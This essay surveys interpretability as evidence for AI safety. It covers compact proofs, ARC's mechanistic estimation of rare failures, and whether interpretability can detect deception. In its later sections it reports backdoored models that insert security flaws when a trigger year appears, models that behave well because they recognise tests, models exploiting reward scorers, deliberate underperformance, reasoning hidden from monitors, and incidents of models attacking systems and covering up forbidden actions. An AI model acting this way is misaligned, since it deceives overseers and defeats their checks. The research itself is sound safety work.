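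Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "smallest". Their example is a network of six parts whose outputs are combined by XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Everything except one copy of x₂ cancels, so the network computes x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
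|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

If the algorithm starts from all six parts, it can remove part 6, whose output is always 0, but removing any other part after that breaks the circuit. It therefore stops with five parts, even though part 1 is enough on its own. This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues proved that their guarantees have this property when the guarantees cover both inputs and patching, provided the activations that can occur together meet a certain condition. Removing parts one at a time then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Parts 2 and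 4 form such a circuit and share nothing with part 1, so even this strict requirement doesn't identify a unique circuit.

The guarantee bounds the remainder, but only near the chosen images. It also doesn't show that the circuit's answers are right, which would need a separate proof. The networks are very small by current standards. The one for handwritten digits has 10,479 parameters, and the largest has 72 filters. Checking ReLU networks is NP-hard in general, so each query had a 45-second search limit, and a few ran out of time.

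### Whether proofs can reach large networks

Later work on compact proofs has tried to remove the need to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) builds them from *crosscoders*, which researchers train to describe a network's activations in all layers at once using one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A proof can start from the outputs that this description predicts and then bound its errors layer by layer:

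error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where K is the most by which layer l can stretch a difference between two sets of activations. If K were 2 in each of 20 layers, an error in the first would grow about a millionfold. New errors arise partly because features interact. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, and it counts the others as error.

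In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. When the researchers penalised interactions during the crosscoder's training, the share rose to 60% and the description remained almost as accurate. The trade-off looked similar for models across three orders of magnitude in size. But the proofs still give useful bounds only within single MLP layers, not for a whole model. They also concern a fixed dataset, so even a tight bound wouldn't cover prompts outside it. Gross told Filan in 2025 that nobody on the project had yet worked out whether such a proof would take less compute than running the model on the whole dataset.

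The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest of four numbers, doesn't expect proofs to succeed for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every interaction between parts of a network, including those with no bearing on the behaviour. Often these interactions are harmless only because they follow no pattern, which is hard to prove. For example, the digits of π look evenly distributed, but nobody has proved that they are. ARC therefore prefers estimates without proof, which assume there is no pattern until someone finds one.

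Gross largely agrees about today's models. In the interview with Filan, he expected no compact proofs about deployed models unless developers retrain them to fit an explanation, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. Retraining could suppress activity that does nothing, but it is harder to deal with activity that one circuit needs and that is noise to another. Networks seem to keep such signals apart by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. But a proof would have to check every pair of directions unless training arranged them systematically. Gross knew of no fundamental obstacle to this, though nobody has shown that it works in a capable model.

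ARC's argument seems right for models that companies train without regard to proof. In the calculation with random signs, the gap grows with the network's width, and better explanations of the main mechanism wouldn't close it, because it comes from the rest of the network. The argument is less decisive against networks that developers design or retrain to be provable, since they can change the weights that cause the gap.

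Proofs can also be useful while they are still limited to small models, because they show where an explanation is incomplete, as they did for 45 of Wu and colleagues' networks. They could also test AI systems that explain other networks, since these systems may give neurons persuasive but wrong labels. A valid proof can't overstate a network's accuracy, and its length and bound indicate how much the explanation achieved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative compact proofs for much larger models a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, and an open problem.

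### Stating what to prove

Every proof about a model's outputs needs a formal statement of the desired output. That statement takes one line when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer, and understanding the network better wouldn't supply one.

Gross suggested to Filan that a weak substitute might be enough. One could try to prove that, for any prompt up to a certain length, a second model would output "no" when asked whether the first model's answer is dangerous. Filan objected that an answer can look good to a judge without being good. Gross replied that a short enough proof would show why the answers look good, and people could then check whether they look good because they are good.

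The theorem would establish only that the second model classifies the answers as acceptable. If that model failed to flag some dangerous instructions, the theorem could still hold on every prompt for a network that produced them. Someone who read the proof might notice the problem, but only by interpreting the mechanism, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the interpretation is correct.

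## Can knowledge of a mechanism give good estimates where no proof is available?

Nobody has a compact proof about a deployed language model, so developers mostly rely on testing samples of prompts. Sampling works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a billion. The chance that a million random tests show no failure at all is

(1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%.

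After a million tests without a failure, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. The developer would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A service that answered a billion prompts a day would fail about once a day.

Knowledge of the mechanism can give the failure rate directly. The extra unit in the adder with one exception is active only when the first number is 40 and the second is 90. If the two numbers are independent and all values are equally likely, the failure rate is 1/113 × 1/113 = 1/12,769. This takes one multiplication instead of tens of thousands of random tests.

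ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the catastrophe rate is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one case, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three rates separately. Multiplying those rates relies on independence, and if the conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be 10^−6, a trillion times higher.

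### Estimates that don't extrapolate

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is derived from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. Suppose a function takes a 20-bit input, a rough analysis of its code suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects only the 100 values it has checked, so its estimate is 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. If the function always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is far too low, and it stays that way until someone supplies the reason the function returns 1.

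The Boolean circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" shows how such a reason can help. If each bit is 1 half the time, each inner "and" gives 1 a quarter of the time, so a gate-by-gate estimate for the whole circuit is ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The true rate is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because it treats the inner gates as independent, although both take x₂ as an input. Knowing that they share this bit is enough to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

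### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that, with the right explanation, mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output, as a number, of a network with architecture M and parameters θ. The input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. The *matching sampling principle* states that every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and every θ has an explanation π of length at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

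1. G_M(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. Condition 1 gives the estimator about as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right side of condition 2 is the expected squared error from averaging that many samples. For ε = 0.001, that is a million samples.

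The explanation π is advice to the estimator, and it can be as unreadable to people as the weights. Without the context, π could contain the average output, and the estimator could copy it. A 100-bit context gives 2^100 averages to estimate, too many for a short π to list, so π has to contain more general information about the network.

The estimator doesn't have to check that π is true. ARC accepts this because a network's average output can be unusual purely by chance, for example if someone tried many random networks and kept the most unusual one. An explanation can include the fact that this selection happened, but not a short proof of it. ARC estimates that making the advice checkable would multiply the allowed running time by the number of parameters, which it considers infeasible in practice.

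ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets conditions 1 and 2, so the principle's content depends entirely on that undefined word. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough about which methods count as mechanistic that the principle can guide their work.

Matching the accuracy of sampling also isn't enough for rare events. If a failure has a small probability p, its variance is about p, so condition 2 allows a squared error of ε²p. An estimator that always returned 0 would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below ε². With a budget of a million samples, an estimate of zero would be acceptable for a failure rate of one in a billion. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee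 this.

### Passing statistics from layer to layer

The most complete results so far concern multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks of the form

M_θ(x) = W_(L+1) φ(W_L … φ(W_1 x) …),

where L is the number of hidden layers, each W is an n × n matrix of random weights, and φ is usually the ReLU function. The inputs are n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Given one particular set of weights, the task is to estimate the average output over all inputs.

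The method follows summary statistics of the activations, called *cumulants*, and never runs the network on an input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how the activations depart from one.

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
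2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no new error.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well around the current mean and variance, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants, up to a chosen order K.
4. After the last matrix, return the estimated mean.

A small network shows where the errors come from. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and let the output be max(0, h₁ − h₂). Each h has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so h₁ − h₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If h₁ − h₂ were normal, the average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282 because h₁ − h₂ is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, so it is not normal. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the sums are much closer to normal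 and the errors are smaller.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best version needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε², whereas sampling needs n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a target ε² no larger than about 1/n². They also compared the method with sampling on ReLU networks of width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations for both. The method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once K reached 4. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling does for the same number of operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to unoptimised code.

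The researchers tested rare events by making the last step output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a small probability. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. Sampling with the same budget is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below 1/5,695. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly two in a hundred million.

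Depth remains a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to find better methods. The networks in the second phase have 16 layers of width 1,024 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). Contestants may use sampling, because ARC ultimately wants whichever method performs best.

### Trained networks

The accuracy figures for random networks are averages over the weights as well as the inputs, so they guarantee little about any one random network and nothing about a trained one. The method works because high-order cumulants are usually small when the weights are random. Training can make a few of them large, and the method would still discard those. ARC expects that the method could use advice about which ones to keep, and that a procedure could update this advice at each training step. So far it has reported only partial progress,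 on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, shows how much work remains. One family of recurrent networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to pick the smaller one. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2^11, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. Those inputs form two thin wedges covering about 1/(2π × 2^11) of all directions in the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured rate, and sampling would need tens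 of thousands of runs to get as close.

Checking each region doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. ARC roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 parameters by exploiting approximate symmetries. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They used this to build a similar network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't derive the 95.3%, because most of the other neurons have dense connections and the small errors in their approximations add up. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

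### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from this principle, which *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC paper, turns into a precise conjecture about Boolean circuits.

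The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so that one can always work backwards from output to input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of all the bit strings, each of them would have a 2^−n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is about

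(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, we expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 10^−445. The number of circuits of any reasonable size grows far too slowly to offset these odds, so for large n we shouldn't expect any circuit to have P by luck. But some circuits have P for an obvious structural reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

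The conjecture states that some polynomial-time verifier V, given a circuit C and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

- If C has P, then V accepts C with some π of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no such π.

V can accept circuits that lack P. Suppose C leaves the first n bits of its input unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different strings then matter, and the chance that C has P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. ARC expects that pointing out the unchanged bits would be enough for V to accept, even though about 63% of such circuits lack P. Acceptance therefore means only that P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

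If V also had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That equation would mean that whenever no input to a Boolean circuit produces a 1, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt it. The equivalence holds because checking P is coNP-complete. To see why it is hard, take any Boolean circuit D with n input bits and build a reversible circuit D′ on three n-bit strings:

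D′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1, and (x, y, z with every bit flipped) if D(x) = 0.

When z is all zeros, the input to D′ ends in n zeros, and the output does too exactly when D(x) = 1. So D′ has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning it never outputs 1. This equivalence makes P coNP-hard to check. ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" instead of "unsatisfiable".

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that advice exists. Someone could build a circuit with P and use cryptography to hide why it has P. The builder's secret key would serve as advice, but nobody else could find it. This is why ARC plans to follow a network through training. The conjecture could also be false, if some circuits have P for reasons that no short advice captures. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible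 to prove that no circuit has P by luck.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding one for a network is about as easy as training the network. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Errors without warning

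Unlike a valid proof, an estimate can overstate a network's accuracy without any sign of error. ARC acknowledges that its heuristic assumptions can fail badly, and replies that a better argument will then explain the failure. That may be true, but it helps only after someone has noticed the failure. Developers can check estimates of common events against samples, but they can't do this for an event with a probability of one in a billion, and they need estimates most for events that rare. Success on moderately rare events would be some evidence that the estimates are reliable for rarer ones, though a single unnoticed correlation can change a very small estimate by a factor of a trillion.

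Training a model to lower the estimate, as ARC proposes, would make this worse. It would favour weights that make catastrophe rare, but also weights for which the estimate is too low. The estimator would have to stay accurate on the weights that training favours, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on average over random networks.

The choice of inputs is another difficulty, because the results for random networks assume normally distributed inputs and nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a language model. ARC would allow estimators to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they analyse the network mechanistically. In its simplest example, the input is a single normally distributed number with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator infers the mean from samples, then calculates the network's average output instead of running the network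 on each sample. ARC argues that training may have shaped the weights to mislead people, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. That seems reasonable for ordinary requests, but some people write prompts to make the model fail, and they will change their prompts once they find one that works.

### What an estimate would support

A successful estimate would support a claim such as "on inputs from this distribution, the model produces an output of this kind about once in a billion runs". This is a claim about the function, but only about its average behavior on that distribution, and it relies on an explanation that may have missed something. It can't establish that the model *never* produces such an output. It also might not hold for a different distribution. If an attacker's prompts triggered the failure a million times as often, a rate of one in a billion would become one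 in a thousand. The same explanation might still help, since it could be used to recalculate the rate for the new distribution if someone could describe that distribution.

The estimate also wouldn't describe the mechanism in words. In the comments on the post, Christiano considers a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. The estimator would never output a statement that the program isn't trying, but it would give a lower chance of winning in those positions. It could also estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something badly wrong, and Christiano expects that number to jump if the model were attempting to seize control. However, the number would stay low if the model could act in a way that no investigation would uncover, because it is an estimate of what investigators would find, not of what the model did.

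## Which safety claims concern outputs, and which concern mechanisms?

Christiano's description of a chess program that plays badly on purpose combines two claims. Suppose two programs make the same move in every position. One is weak, and the other works out the best move and then plays whatever the weak program would have played. Both lose equally often, because "loses often" is an extensional property, but only the second has the intensional property "loses on purpose". Safety claims about language models are also either extensional or intensional, but their wording often makes it hard to tell which.

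### Six common claims

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives dangerous instructions | Extensional | A proof that covers every permitted prompt; tests can only limit the failure rate |
| Has no hidden trigger | Extensional, if a trigger is an input that sets off bad outputs | The same kind of proof, or, more weakly, a failed search by methods that usually find such triggers |
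| Plans ahead | Intensional | Activations that carry a later step before the model writes the earlier ones, and that affect those earlier steps |
| Represents that it is being tested | Intensional | Activations that track whether a prompt is a test, however it is worded, and that affect the model's behaviour |
| Is deceptive | Intensional on most definitions | Misleading outputs, together with evidence of what the model represents as true and what it aims at |
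| Does not use a protected attribute | Depends on the meaning of "use" | Decisions that stay the same when only the attribute changes, or a calculation in which the attribute plays no part |

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a hidden trigger into models by training them to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Anyone who tried both years could see the difference in the outputs. But some people use "trigger" for the component that detects the input. A network could have a trigger in this intensional sense and produce no bad outputs, because the component has no working connection to the output. Further training might restore that connection.

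Planning is intensional because a lookup table could produce the same text without planning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The couplet alone could not have shown when the model chose the rhyme.

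The claim that a model does not use a protected attribute, such as sex or race, has at least three meanings. Suppose one lending program approves everyone who earns more than £30,000. A second program adds five points to every man's score, subtracts them again, and then applies the same rule. The programs are extensionally equal because they always make the same decisions, but only the second uses the applicant's sex in its calculation. A third program never receives the applicant's sex, so neither its calculation nor its decisions can depend on that input. It approves everyone taller than 170 cm, and therefore approves far more men than women. Whether approval rates are equal depends on the function and on who applies. American discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns the reasons for a decision, from disparate impact, which concerns its results.

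### Two meanings of lying

We can identify a lie from the model's output and the facts if any false answer counts as a lie, but we also need to know what the model believes if a lie must contradict its beliefs. Researchers use both kinds of definition. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a research catalogue, lists work on detecting lies and deception and notes that some of this work defines them as requiring intent.

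Suppose two networks both answer "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. The first has learned the wrong city. In the second, the activations carry "Canberra" until a late layer replaces it. Both networks lied if lying means giving a false answer, but at most the second lied if lying means saying something the model believes is false in order to mislead. A model that believed the capital was Sydney and answered "Canberra" to mislead someone would be lying only by the second definition.

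Outputs can provide evidence about beliefs. If the second network answers a crossword clue with "Canberra", it evidently has the information. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour could be all the evidence. Chalmers compares two versions of *radical interpretation*, the project of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson's version (1973) allows the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis's (1974) allows all the physical facts. If a network output "Sydney" in every context while its activations carried "Canberra", Lewis's interpreter might conclude that it believed the answer was Canberra, but Davidson's would have no reason to. On Davidson's version, even the second definition of lying is therefore extensional, provided that "behaviour" includes what the model would output on every possible input.

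Reading beliefs from activations is also difficult. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that probes detect correlations rather than causes. For example, a probe that separates true statements from false ones might have learned to detect what most people would say.

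Deception in the ordinary sense requires a misleading output, a belief that the output is misleading, and an aim to mislead someone. A developer could measure how often users form false beliefs, without testing for the belief or the aim in the model. That is easier, but it doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies.

### Confirming a failure and ruling one out

Studying a model's mechanism can suggest an input on which the model should fail, and running the model once on that input settles whether it does. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues mapped the activations of an image classifier and noticed that the region for great white sharks included something like the stitching on a baseball. They added a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier labelled it a great white shark. This failure would be real even if their account of the mechanism were wrong. Similarly, Gao and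 colleagues correctly predicted in 2025 that their language model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones.

In larger models, the step from mechanism to failure is often less direct. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, discusses an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, which might have been why it behaved well. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that represented being tested and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Nanda concluded that a simple way of steering the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

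That experiment confirmed a prediction only about an altered network. To confirm that the original network fails, someone would have to find a prompt that it doesn't classify as a test and on which it misbehaves.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can suggest such prompts. Its two modules start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. This rewards the first module for including information that helps rebuild the activation, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand.

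While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their findings by other methods, including changing the prompts. For instance, if the tool's description suggests that a detail makes a scenario look fake, a researcher can remove that detail and run the unaltered model again.

Internal analysis can also guide the search for a hidden aim. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so their result doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave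 their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed without the training data.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden trigger, that an audit finds 60% of triggers, and that it never raises a false alarm because the auditors confirm each trigger by running the model. The chance that a model has a trigger after a clean audit is

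(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden trigger, and an audit finds none. If the audit detects 95% of triggers, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If whoever planted a trigger would have hidden it from the audit's methods, the chance stays at 10%. Auditors can measure their success rate on triggers that colleagues have planted, but real ones may be harder to find. This limit is a practical counterpart of the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which implies that a general procedure can confirm that a program outputs a given word but not that it never does.

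It is harder to confirm that a mechanism exists than that a bad output does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions. The standard analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Likewise, if a researcher tests 100,000 features of a neural network for deception, and the test wrongly flags one in a thousand, about 100 will look like "deception features" by chance.

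Many interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. If a method finds that a random network represents whether it is being tested, the same finding in a trained network provides little evidence.

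### Block's lookup table

Even a complete list of outputs might not be enough to settle some claims. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue this about intelligence.

1. Fix a maximum length for a typed conversation, such as an hour. The number of possible conversations is then finite.
2. Programmers list every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible.
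3. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line.
4. After each new sentence from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again prints the next line.

The machine would pass any test of that length. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. An intelligent person could give exactly the same replies, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces them.

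Functionalists can accept this conclusion. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. The table has nothing that plays the role of a belief or draws an inference, so a functionalist can deny that it thinks. Block's argument is an objection only to views that define intelligence by inputs and outputs.

A behaviourist could reply that Block's lookup-table machine really is intelligent and that we hesitate to say so because we know how it works. Stuart Shieber argued in 2014 that a table for even a fairly short conversation would not fit in the universe, so anything that passes such a test must work in some other way. Block had anticipated this objection and answered that the machine needs only to be logically possible, since his argument is about what intelligence is. Both points seem right. Good conversation doesn't logically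 guarantee intelligence, but in practice it is strong evidence that the system uses something more compact than a table, though it doesn't show what.

Block's argument doesn't apply to harm caused by a model's outputs. If a lookup table matched a language model's reply to every prompt, it would give the same dangerous instructions, and users would be no safer with one than with the other.

### Models that agree only on the tests

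Developers can observe a language model's outputs on only some of its possible inputs, which gives them a separate reason to study its mechanism. Suppose one model always refuses harmful requests, and another refuses them only when it represents that someone is checking. If the second model represents this during every test, the two models will give the same test results, and they will differ only when that representation is absent.

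*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which a model that turned against its developers could succeed "dangerous inputs". Testing a model by giving it a real opportunity of this kind would be reckless, so developers have to infer what it would do from its behaviour on safe inputs. That inference depends on why the model behaves well on them. If researchers suppress a model's representation that someone is checking and it stops refusing harmful requests, they have a reason to distrust its test results. A model that refuses for reasons unrelated to being checked should keep refusing.

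The claim that matters here, that a model "refuses even when nobody is checking", is still extensional because it concerns the model's outputs. The mechanism is evidence for that claim, whereas "plans ahead" is a claim about the mechanism itself. Even if two models now give the same outputs for every input, later training can make them behave differently, as the two networks that drew the same skull suggest.

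### How far researchers rely on these methods

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and developers can discover one only by trying it. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. The claim that all jailbreaks are blocked covers every prompt, so it is much harder to support than an explanation of any number of known jailbreaks.

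In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that standard behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and deliberately trying to provoke failures, are inadequate for sophisticated problems such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping other goals. But they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to address these problems, and they warn that a partial or incorrect understanding could create false confidence.

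In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) is more pessimistic about the most capable future systems. Nanda once believed that interpretability could detect deception very reliably, but now thinks that neither interpretability nor black-box testing can. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no correct answers to check their explanations against, and a model might learn to hide its reasoning. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception seems especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

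Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several defences, because methods with different weaknesses can catch cases the others miss. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their misses are independent, only 4% of those cases get past both. The share rises to 20%, the same as with one check, if both always miss the same cases. A model that learned to hide its intentions from both would push the share towards 20%.

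One commenter replied that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run their explanation instead of the model and leave out the rest. This would work for the adder with one exception, because a program that only adds modulo 113 doesn't have the exception. But another commenter thought that existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda added that many pieces that each make sense could still do something unexpected together, and that exact activation values might carry information missing from the explanation.

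Another reply was that white-box evidence is sometimes necessary, however imperfect it is. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results in every black-box test that developers run, those results can't distinguish them. The commenter conceded that two models with the same safe output on every possible input would pose no problem. The argument therefore depends on the tests not covering every possible input. It shows that developers need evidence beyond those tests, but not that today's tools can provide it.

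A third commenter pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda would be "shocked" if probes exceeded 99% on unfamiliar kinds of input in new generations of models. Even 99% accuracy would produce many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive, and a probe classifies 99% of both deceptive and honest responses correctly. It flags 99 deceptive responses and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged responses are deceptive. The probe can still be useful, because it takes little compute to run and a slower check can examine the 10,098 responses it flags.

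The largest research teams have since moved towards such practical uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced that their team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team's main goal used to be to fully understand how models work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

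One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

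The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators already know what the model did and want to know why. That question is intensional, and they can answer it without predicting the model's output on any other input. A monitor likewise examines one run at a time. An alarm gives people something specific to check, but the absence of an alarm shows only that the monitor detected nothing in that run.
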